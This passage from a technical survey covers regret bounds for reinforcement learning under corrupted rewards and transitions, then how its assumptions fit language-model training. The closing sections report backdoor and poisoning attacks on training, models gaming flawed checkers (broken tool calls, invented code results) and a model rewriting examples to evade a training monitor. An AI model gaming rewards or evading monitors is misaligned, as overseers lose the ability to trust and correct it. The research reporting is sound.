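where 𝒯 is the operator for the nominal MDP, 𝒯_k is the one for the corrupted MDP, and V may give each state any value between 0 and 1. For a single state-action pair, this works out as the change in average reward (on the original scale) plus H times the probability that the adversary moved. The factor H is there because a patient sent to the wrong state can lose everything the rest of the episode was worth.

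In one lightly corrupted episode of the two-visit clinic, a new patient on X improves with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, and an improving patient on X recovers with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9. In another episode, which is wholly corrupted, every patient who starts on X gets worse, every patient who starts on Y gets quick relief and improves, and no second treatment works.

| Measure | Lightly corrupted | Wholly corrupted |
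|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Reward deviation c^r | 0.05 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Transition deviation c^p | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Bellman deviation | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.5 |
| Value of the X-first plan (nominally 0.82) | 0.745 | 0 |

Counting treats the two episodes as equally bad, although the X-first plan loses 0.075 in one and everything in the other. This matters most when small errors are common. If X's chance of improving a patient is 0.799 instead of 0.8 in each of a million episodes, the count is a million, and any bound that uses it is useless. The total Bellman deviation is only 2,000.

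A bound that uses the Bellman deviation also covers the counting model, because each episode adds at most H + 1 to the total. The reverse does not hold. The two measures coincide in some problems. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, for example, the adversary can only flip a yes-or-no label, so every corruption has the same size.

### Running several guesses side by side

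If the learner knows a limit on the total corruption C, UCBVI with a widened bonus has regret of order √K + C, ignoring other factors. COBE, a method by Wei and colleagues, gets the same rate without knowing C. It runs several copies of such an algorithm, each with a different guess for C, and compares their rewards.

To keep the numbers simple, this example measures corruption by counting corrupted episodes. With a million patients, the lowest guess is about √K, rounded to 1,024 to make it a power of two. The other copies use 2,048, 4,096 and so on. Before each episode, the learner picks one copy at random, and only that copy chooses the policy and records the result. The copy with the lowest guess runs in about half of the episodes, the next in a quarter, and the next in an eighth.

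The adversary commits before this draw, so a copy that runs in a quarter of the episodes meets about a quarter of the corruption, or about 512 corrupted episodes if the total is 2,048. The copy that guesses 4,096 runs in an eighth of the episodes, so it would also meet about 512 if its guess were correct. Every copy therefore allows for about the same amount of corruption in its own data, plus a logarithmic margin for bad luck. Copies with higher guesses are safer only because they run less often.

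Suppose the adversary corrupts 1,500 episodes early on. The lowest copy encounters about 750 of them, more than it allowed for, and settles on the Y-first plan. The next copy encounters about 375 and correctly settles on X-first. After 400,000 patients, the lowest copy has treated 200,000 and earned 0.68 × 200,000 = 136,000. The next has treated 100,000 and earned 82,000. To compare them, the learner divides each total by the copy's share of the episodes, which gives 272,000 and 328,000. If the allowances for learning, chance and corruption add up to less than the difference of 56,000, the learner drops the lowest guess and starts again with the remaining ones.

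The test works because the scaled totals should all be close to what the optimal policy would have earned. If a copy's guess is high enough, its regret bound keeps its scaled total from falling far below that figure. Only luck or corruption can push a total far above it, and the test allows for both. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test never triggers an alarm while the total corruption so far is within the lowest guess. An alarm therefore means that the lowest guess was too low.

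An alarm does not identify the corrupt episodes, because the test uses only the total reward of each copy. The 1,500 corrupt episodes could be anywhere among the 400,000. After an alarm, the learner starts fresh copies and does not try to sort its records.

The test can also fail to trigger when the lowest guess is too low. This does little harm, because at least one copy always has a high enough guess, so it earns nearly as much reward as the optimal policy. If the test doesn't trigger, no copy with a lower guess has fallen far behind that one.

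Each restart doubles the lowest guess, and each stage adds regret of at most about √K plus that guess. The guesses 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on add up to less than twice the last one. If any restart has happened, the last guess is at most about 2C, so the total regret is of order √K + C. SUPERVISED.C, by contrast, begins with guesses far below √K, and its reliable layer may run only once in C episodes. COBE can skip the low guesses because worst-case regret is of order √K anyway.

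The guarantee describes how regret grows, but the constants in the proof are too conservative for a clinic of this size. With δ = 0.1 and each episode's total reward scaled to at most 1, the allowances for chance and corruption exceed 100,000 by the end of a million-patient run. A copy that always used Y-first would fall behind by only 70,000, so the test would never detect it.

Starting at √K also loses the logarithmic regret that is possible when the best policy is clearly better than the rest. Wei and colleagues recover it with a longer procedure, G-COBE. It first picks the policy that the lowest copy has used most often as its candidate for the best. It then follows this candidate in most episodes and occasionally runs an algorithm restricted to the other policies, to check that the candidate's lead is real. If the lead is too small, it goes back and raises its guess. Its regret is of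 order min{1/Δ, √K} + C, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. In the clinic, the second-best policy also starts with X but gives X to patients who return worse. It is worth 0.78, so Δ is 0.04 and 1/Δ is 25, compared with 1,000 for √K. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and the bound is √K + C again.

### What the bounds allow in a million episodes

The table compares the worst-case bounds for K = 1,000,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and all factors of S, A and H. An episode is worth at most 1, so a bound of 1,000,000 or more is vacuous.

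| Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C√K + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | 110,000 | 2,000,000 (vacuous) | vacuous |
| √K + C² (Chen and colleagues) | 11,000 | 1,001,000 (vacuous) | vacuous |
| √K + C^(1/3)K^(2/3) (general methods for changing environments) | 47,000 | 101,000 | 216,000 |
| √K + C (Wei and colleagues) | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The definition of C varies slightly between rows, but when whole episodes are corrupted, the definitions differ only by factors of H, which the table omits. All of these bounds apply to an adversary that cannot see the learner's random draw.

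Under the √K + C bound, corruption adds less loss than ordinary learning does until the adversary corrupts more than √K episodes, which is 0.1% of the total here. Beyond that point, the loss grows in proportion to the number of corrupted episodes. If a fixed 1% of episodes are corrupt, the average loss per episode levels off at about 0.01, however long the run. The bounds with C² give no guarantee at that level of corruption.

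Wei and colleagues' algorithm is also practical to run, whereas the running time of Chen and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of policies, which is exponential in the number of states.

### The loss that no algorithm avoids

No algorithm can guarantee a bound better than linear in C against the nominal benchmark. In the two-world example, about 1,000 corrupted episodes make every algorithm lose at least 275 recoveries in one of the worlds, which is at least a quarter of a recovery per corrupted episode. This loss remains even if the adversary stops after the example's 11,000 patients, so the argument also applies to longer runs.

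Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, give a lower bound that also grows with the size of the problem. Their adversary is strong: after each action, it decides whether to replace the reward and the next state, and C counts the steps it corrupts. If the learner knows C, its regret must be at least of order

√(SAK) + CSA

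The corruption term comes from the dilemma described earlier for a clinic with many unrelated drugs.

Wu and colleagues match this bound with an optimistic algorithm. Its bonus treats only n − C of the n visits to a state-action pair as sure to be genuine. Its regret is of order √(SAK) + S²A + CSA. With three states, two actions, a million episodes and C = 100, the three terms are about 2,450, 18 and 600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

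Their second lower bound applies when C is unknown. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order √K + K^α C^β for every C and K, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. This condition follows from the attack described earlier, in which a strong adversary falsifies the few trials of an action that looks inferior. About √K corrupted trials can cause a loss of order K, so K^α C^β must be at least of order K when C = √K. Both C² and C√K satisfy the condition, but C alone does not. The condition does not apply to Wei and colleagues' bound because that bound assumes a weak adversary.

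Against such a weak adversary, it is less clear that corruption must cause more loss in a larger problem, and in bandits it need not. In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) compare the lower bound, which is of order C, with the guarantee of Gupta and colleagues' BARBAR algorithm, which is C times the number of arms. With ten arms and C = 100, the lower bound is 100 and BARBAR's guarantee is 1,000. Hu and Chen's framework, BARBAT, improves on BARBAR's guarantee.

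### Lower regret against the corrupted rewards

These lower bounds are for regret on the nominal MDP. As explained earlier, Jin and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed policy on the corrupted MDPs instead, and reach √K + C^P, where C^P is the total change to transitions. They also prove a sharper bound for environments in which the uncorrupted losses are well behaved:

U + √(U · C^L) + C^P

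Here C^L is the total change to the losses, and U depends on the gaps between good and bad actions. With U = 100, a total change of 10,000 to the losses adds 1,000 to the bound, while the same total change to the transitions adds 10,000.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a regret bound of the same U + √(UC) form for a method that updates the policy directly, state by state. It assumes that only the losses are corrupted and that the transitions are fixed but unknown to the learner.

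The √C rate does not carry over to every problem with more structure. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs linear bandits in which an action at distance s from the best one is worse by only s^p, for an even number p of at least 4, so actions near the best one are almost equally good and hard to tell apart. When C is proportional to √T, regret must be at least of order C^((p−2)/(p−1)). This is C^(2/3) for p = 4 and C^(8/9) for p = 10, and the exponent approaches 1 as p grows. The result applies to these action sets, and other sets of the same general kind may still allow √C.

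### When the learner has to generalise

In a small MDP, the learner keeps a separate average for each state-action pair, so a false record affects only one average. With many states, the learner has to generalise, for instance by assuming rewards are linear in d known features. A false record can then distort the estimates for very different state-action pairs, and widening the error margins is no longer enough.

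Wei and colleagues show this with an example that we can restate as a dosing problem. A clinic changes each patient's dose, and the effect is w times the change, where the true w is 1. The clinic can raise or lower the dose by one unit for the first 100 patients, but by only 0.01 for all later patients. The adversary reverses the first 100 results, so w appears to be −1. Ordinary least squares weights each result by the square of the dose change, so a later result counts for 0.0001 as much as an early one, and it takes a million honest results to cancel the 100 false ones. Until then, the clinic lowers every dose it should raise and loses 0.02 per patient, or about 20,000 in total. In general, the loss is of order √(CK). Widening the margin around the estimate does not help, even if the clinic knows C, because the margin is symmetric around the wrong value and the optimistic choice still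 has the wrong sign.

He and colleagues' algorithm remedies this by giving less weight to results in directions where the learner is still uncertain. If this reduced the combined influence of the first 100 patients to that of one patient, about 10,000 later patients would cancel it, with a loss of about 200. For linear contextual bandits, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still gives He and colleagues' rate of d√T + dC as optimal. It notes that most work in this area assumes that the genuine noise rarely takes extreme values.

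Two further papers extend the weights beyond linear models. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) applies them to nonlinear reward functions and to MDPs. Its learner uses a bonus to favor uncertain actions, but the weights reduce the influence of the results. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses the same idea to fit a model of the transitions, assuming for simplicity that the rewards are known.

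A learner that does not know C can run COBE on top of an algorithm for linear problems if the adversary is weak. Wei and colleagues achieve regret of order √K + C for linear MDPs this way, but only with a base algorithm that is too slow to run in practice. With an efficient base algorithm, C is replaced by a root-mean-square total, √(K · Σ_k c_k²), which is larger when the same amount of corruption is concentrated in fewer episodes. Suppose the deviations add up to 1,000 over a million episodes. If they are spread evenly, the root-mean-square total is also 1,000. If they are concentrated in 1,000 episodes with a deviation of 1 each, as they can be when an adversary corrupts whole episodes, the total is about 31,600.

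The bound on loss also grows with the number of features, d. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives Wei and colleagues' bound for linear contextual bandits with unknown C as order d^4.5 √T + d⁴C. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 32 million, so the bound is vacuous. If the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, later work reduces the bound to d√T + d^1.5 C, or about 13,000 when C = 100. The 2026 paper extends this result to contexts that follow a Markov chain, in which each context depends on the one before.

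### Why transitions need a budget

A learner can cope with an adversary that can change rewards without limit as long as the transitions stay fixed, and this now holds even with linear function approximation. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear MDPs with regret of order √K over K episodes when an adversary sets the losses in every episode. Earlier efficient algorithms reached only K^(3/4), which for a million episodes is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √K.

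Unlimited control over transitions is different. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that regret against the best fixed policy is then at least of order

min{√(2^H K), K}

even with two actions and at most two states per step. With H = 10 and a million episodes, this is about 32,000. With H = 20, it is a million, so the learner may learn nothing useful in the whole run.

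The proof uses a modified combination lock. In an ordinary lock, a learner can work out the code one digit at a time, because it sees whether each action moved it along the chain. Here the code stays the same, but the adversary relabels the states at random in every episode, so the learner can't tell from the state it reaches whether the last digit was right. It can learn only from the reward at the end, which requires the whole code, so the task is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms. The adversary can choose all the relabellings before the run starts, so it does not need to adapt to the learner.

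*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that similar hardness can arise when the opponent is not trying to cause it. In a Markov game, two players' actions jointly determine the rewards and transitions. If the opponent follows one fixed strategy that depends on the history of the episode, the learner's regret can be of order min{K, 2^H}, because such an opponent can imitate an environment with hidden states. If the opponent instead picks at random among only H simple strategies, the bound is lower by only a factor of H.

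These problems are exponentially hard because the learner never sees the transition probabilities that were in force. If the opponent in the Markov game reveals its strategy after each episode, Liu, Wang and Jin achieve regret of order √(H⁴S²AK) against the best Markovian policy. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* has a similar result for MDPs: if the learner sees the full transition function after each episode, regret is at most of order √(H³S²AK log A), even when it sees losses only for its own actions. For 20 visits, three states, two drugs and a million patients, this expression is about 316,000, compared with a maximum possible regret of 20 million. The required computation is still intractable in the worst case.

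Recent work has established the best possible rates when the transitions stay hidden. The same paper shows that the rate against Markovian policies is √(A^H SK). *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) establishes the rate of √((SA)^H K) given at the outset, for policies that may use the history of the episode. For the clinic with ten visits, the Markovian bound drops below K after about 3,000 patients, compared with 60 million for the history-dependent bound.

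Regret in these problems eventually grows more slowly than K, but when episodes are long, this happens too late to matter. Limiting the number of corrupted episodes avoids the problem because the lock keeps its usual labels in all the others, where the learner can work out the code. Using a weaker benchmark also avoids it. Tian and colleagues compare the learner with the value it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and achieve regret of order K^(2/3) without any limit on corruption.

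### A few adversarial steps in every episode

A budget on total change does not suit an environment with one permanently unreliable part. Suppose patients in a longer version of the clinic see a specialist between two particular visits, and the specialist's decisions follow no stable pattern. The transition at that step may then change in every episode, so the total deviation C grows in proportion to K, and a bound like √K + C is vacuous even though every other step is reliable.

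*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* studies this case. The transitions may be adversarial at a fixed set of Λ steps, the same in every episode, and the losses may be adversarial everywhere. Against history-dependent policies, regret is of order

H · S^Λ · √(KSA^(Λ+1))

plus terms that do not depend on Λ. The exponential cost falls on Λ and not on the whole horizon. With 20 visits, three states, two drugs and a million patients, the formula gives about 208,000 for one adversarial step and 882,000 for two, ignoring constants and logarithms. The other terms add about 1.8 million, out of a possible 20 million. Each further adversarial step multiplies the formula by S√A, or about 4.2, and from five steps on it is vacuous. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the benchmark is Markovian, the factor that grows with Λ depends only on the number of actions.

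Algorithms for adversarial losses usually work with the probability that a policy reaches each state and takes each action. In the clinic, that probability changes between episodes because it depends on the specialist. The method splits it into a factor that the adversary doesn't control and one that it does. The first is the probability that a patient later reaches a certain state, assuming that the specialist step turned an improving patient on X into a worse one. This factor depends only on the policy and the reliable steps, so it is stable and the learner can optimise over it. The second is the probability that the specialist step would do this in the current episode, which the learner has to estimate from the trajectories. The learner needs a separate calculation for every combination of outcomes at the adversarial steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with Λ.

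If the learner does not know which steps are adversarial, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps. With 20 visits and two adversarial steps, there are 190 sets. EXP3 chooses among the copies, but a copy gets feedback only when it runs, so the learner has to pick one uniformly at random in a fraction K^(−1/3) of the episodes, or 1% of a million patients. This exploration and the remaining errors in the estimates add regret of order K^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million patients, compared with 1,000 for √K. The paper suggests that this extra regret may come from treating the copies as black boxes, and that an algorithm that learned which steps were unreliable could do better.

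## Where the assumptions match real training and where they do not

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that every episode starts fresh, that one fixed environment produces the clean episodes, and that few episodes are corrupt. Many also assume that the adversary commits to its corruption before the learner's random draw, and that the learner isn't told which episodes to distrust. Real training tends to satisfy some of these assumptions and violate others. Experiments on corrupted training also mostly use a simpler adversary than the theory does, so their results may not apply to the adversaries the theory considers.

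### Simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues ran the false-reward test described earlier on six simulated robots. They tried seven magnitudes of corruption against each learner, kept the most damaging one, and repeated every run with three random seeds. TRPO failed on all six tasks, while FPG, here a filtered version of TRPO, did about as well as TRPO does on clean data. In a demonstration with rewards multiplied by 100, a running robot trained with TRPO learned to run backwards, while one trained with FPG still learned to run forwards.

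These tasks reset after each episode and their physics never changes, so they fit the first two assumptions well. They violate the assumptions of FPG's theorem, such as linear predictions of future reward, which makes FPG's success on them more encouraging. But the adversary was much weaker than the one in the theorem. It did not corrupt the transitions, and it adapted only in that the researchers tuned the size of its corruption to each learner.

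Some later papers do study attackers that respond during the run. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and reverses or shrinks rewards whenever the learner has been doing well. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes an adaptive attacker in bandit problems. In both papers, the attackers corrupt only rewards.

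No published experiment appears to test the full adversary of the 2019 model, which replaces whole episodes in response to the learner, so the evidence that a learner can withstand it is mathematical.

### Resets between episodes

Training a language model with an automatic checker fits the reset assumption almost perfectly. An episode is one answer to one problem, and every answer starts from the problem statement. The state is the text so far, so each new word determines the next state. An adversary can therefore corrupt only the problem and the reward, unless the model also interacts with tools or users.

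Agents that use tools need a resettable copy of their working environment. The software company Cursor uses sandboxed virtual machines for this when training its coding agent, Composer, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. But Cursor also trains Composer on live use. It converts billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version into rewards, and can release a new version every five hours. Nobody resets a user's project between requests, so a bad edit in one request can spoil the next. A single corrupted episode could therefore affect many later ones, and counting it once would understate the damage.

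*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies learning without resets, from a single unbroken trajectory generated by a fixed policy. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates one estimate per step. At each step, with probability ε, the learner sees a false reward, which the adversary can set to any value using the whole history.

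Their algorithm trims extreme rewards before averaging and rejects any average that falls outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, its error is of order 1/√T + √ε, ignoring other factors. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the √ε term.

This error is larger than the order-ε limit in earlier sections because genuine rewards may also take extreme values. Suppose 1% of the rewards for some action are 10 and the rest are 0. The action is worth 0.1 on average if the tens are genuine, and 0 if the adversary invented them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same share of false values could shift the average by at most 0.01.

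The adversary in this model chooses what to falsify, but the coin flip determines when, so it cannot save its corruption for the early steps or for a rarely tried action. The transitions are also genuine throughout, so the result does not cover an adversary that controls whole episodes.

Some training involves no new episodes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, studies attacks on a fixed set of human preferences. Online learners can adapt to an unknown share of corruption, but *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that no offline algorithm can do so when the data do not cover every relevant action.

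### One fixed environment

The nominal environment stays the same when the learner trains on a fixed set of problems with fixed tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used such a set of 374 short programming problems, with three tests for each.

The mix of training environments can be less stable in commercial training. In its 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported adding several environments after it saw worrying behaviour in early internal use. The new environments penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access and making destructive changes. The best policy could differ between the old mix and the new one, though neither was corrupt. If the change came halfway through a run and we counted every later episode as corrupt, C would be half of K and the guarantees would be useless.

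Live use changes too, partly in response to the model. daily.dev reports that Cursor's live training of Composer 1.5 made its edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. The fault was in the reward calculation and involved no adversary.

### How many episodes are corrupt

The share of episodes affected by a training error can vary widely. Two errors at Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to the code that assigns rewards. The company wanted to keep the two separate so that training would not teach the model to hide its reasoning. One error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The other affected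 about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview.

In a run of a million episodes, the smaller of these errors would affect fewer than 100 episodes and the larger about 80,000. Under a regret bound of √K + C, the smaller error would add less to the bound than ordinary learning does, while the larger would allow an average loss of about 8% of the maximum reward. These figures are upper limits, because exposing the reasoning may not have changed the reward. Regret also wouldn't capture the main concern, because a model that hides its reasoning can still earn full reward.

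The smaller error occurred near the end of training, and Redwood Research thinks this could have made it more influential. In the theory, early corruption does the most damage, but little training remains to undo late corruption.

**Random errors.** Many experiments on language models flip rewards at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a common method that writes a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let J be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their simplified model, p changes at the rate

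dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model improves. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, which slows learning but leads to the same result in the end. If the two shares are swapped, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code and saw the same reversal when J became negative.

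Plesner and colleagues' experiment comes closer to whole-episode corruption. With probability p (now the noise rate), they reversed every test result for every answer in a group. This reverses the direction of that group's update, so on average a fraction 1 − 2p of the learning signal remains. The table compares this fraction with the drop in score they measured for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 89.0% without noise.

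| Groups reversed | Average signal left | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | less than 1 point |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 40% | 20% | substantial |

The estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

An adversary that chose which groups to corrupt could do much more harm than random noise with the same budget. Suppose a quarter of the problems produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, and on the rest all the answers score the same. A group with equal scores provides no training signal, so reversing its scores has no effect. Random noise at 20% reverses a fifth of the mixed groups, which leaves 60% of the signal. An adversary that knows the current policy can predict which problems will produce mixed groups before seeing any answers, and use its whole budget to reverse four-fifths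 of those groups. The average signal is then 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a later pass could correct an error from an earlier one. A wrong answer key is fixed before training starts, so it causes the same grading error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on 12,769 maths problems, all with wrong answer keys. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on clean data, and no better than when they rewarded only correct formatting.

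Earlier studies had reported a smaller loss from wrong answer keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such data set were right. Five methods meant to improve training did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the keys were wrong.

The usual assumption that a run is mostly clean can fail in real training, because most of an answer key can be wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used data set for writing database queries and corrected 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In this case, C grows in proportion to K.

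A learner can trigger some of a checker's errors through the answers it gives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on decimal arithmetic with checkers that made consistent mistakes. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled.

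Two other checkers each accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models improved but did not reach normal performance. When it was "python", their accuracy fell almost to zero because they learned to write code with an invented result instead of doing the calculation.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and a checker with a very low initial rate could still cause a collapse. The number of false rewards rose because the learner adapted to the checkers, which were not themselves adaptive. A limit on C that seems safe at the start of training can therefore be exceeded even without an adversary.

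### Who moves first

When Anthropic's developers added environments, they followed the same order of moves as the adversary in the 2019 model, although their intention was benign. They watched how a version of their model behaved, then changed its training environments before it produced its next answers. Wrong answer keys are also fixed before the model samples its answers, but nobody chose them by looking at the policy.

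Attackers with access to the training system can wait until an episode ends before corrupting it. In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training. It sees every state, action and reward in the finished episode, then alters some of the records before the learner uses them. This attacker has more information than at any of the five levels described earlier, because it knows how the whole episode turned out.

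The attacker wants to plant a backdoor, so that the learner takes an action of the attacker's choice whenever a certain pattern appears in its observations and behaves normally otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in six environments, including driving, video games and trading, with three seeds each. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in all six, and the learner still earned at least 96.5% of its normal return. Two earlier attacks had to decide at each step without seeing the rest of the episode. One succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time, and the other between 0.2% and 99.3%.

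Neither C nor nominal regret describes this attack well. The attacker's budget is a share of steps, so at a rate of 0.5% the attacker would alter five steps in an episode of 1,000. If this happened in every episode, C would equal K. Yet nominal regret would stay low, because the backdoor's trigger pattern does not occur in the nominal environment. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops another class of backdoor attack, recommends isolating training systems to keep attackers out.

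Shared training gives outsiders access by design. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a system in which several computers write answers, pool them, and each train a model on the pool. A quarter of the answers came from an attacker who knew the problems, the reward function and worked solutions. These answers earned rewards under the normal rules but contained unwanted material. Within 40 rounds of training, an irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers. A false piece of arithmetic reached about 90% of answers, and unwanted code reached more than 50%.

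The rewards in this attack are correct by the checker's rules. However, the theory of corrupted episodes assumes that the learner's policy produced the actions in its records, and that assumption is false in this attack.

The same risk arises in real training runs. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on computers that anyone could contribute. Each contributor received the current model and used it to write answers, so a dishonest contributor could have chosen the sampled answers as well as seen them. The project therefore assigned the problems itself, checked that contributors had used the right model and sampled from it properly, and rejected rewards outside a set range.

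### Whether the corruption stays hidden

The theory assumes that the learner never finds out about the corruption. Anthropic's larger error fits that assumption only for the period it went unnoticed, which was long enough to affect Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well. The company later traced the error to graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

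Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 of them include at least one affected sample is over 99.9%. If only 0.01% are affected, the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes the model's reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes.

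Other systems can identify some false data during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model rechecks answers that a simple rule rejected, because such rules often reject correct answers to maths problems. Blagoev and colleagues filtered shared answers by their probability under the model or by another language model's judgement. These filters stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long. That attack got through because a long correct answer from an attacker looks like an honest one.

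A model can score well even when its training was flawed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned shortcuts in flawed environments, such as overstating their confidence or manipulating an exposed score. Their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved.

Monitoring the episodes themselves works better, but an adaptive opponent weakens it. In Anthropic's test on realistic examples of models exploiting faulty rewards, its training monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught, to try to evade it. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and had up to 50 attempts, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because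 it does not train its models against the monitor.
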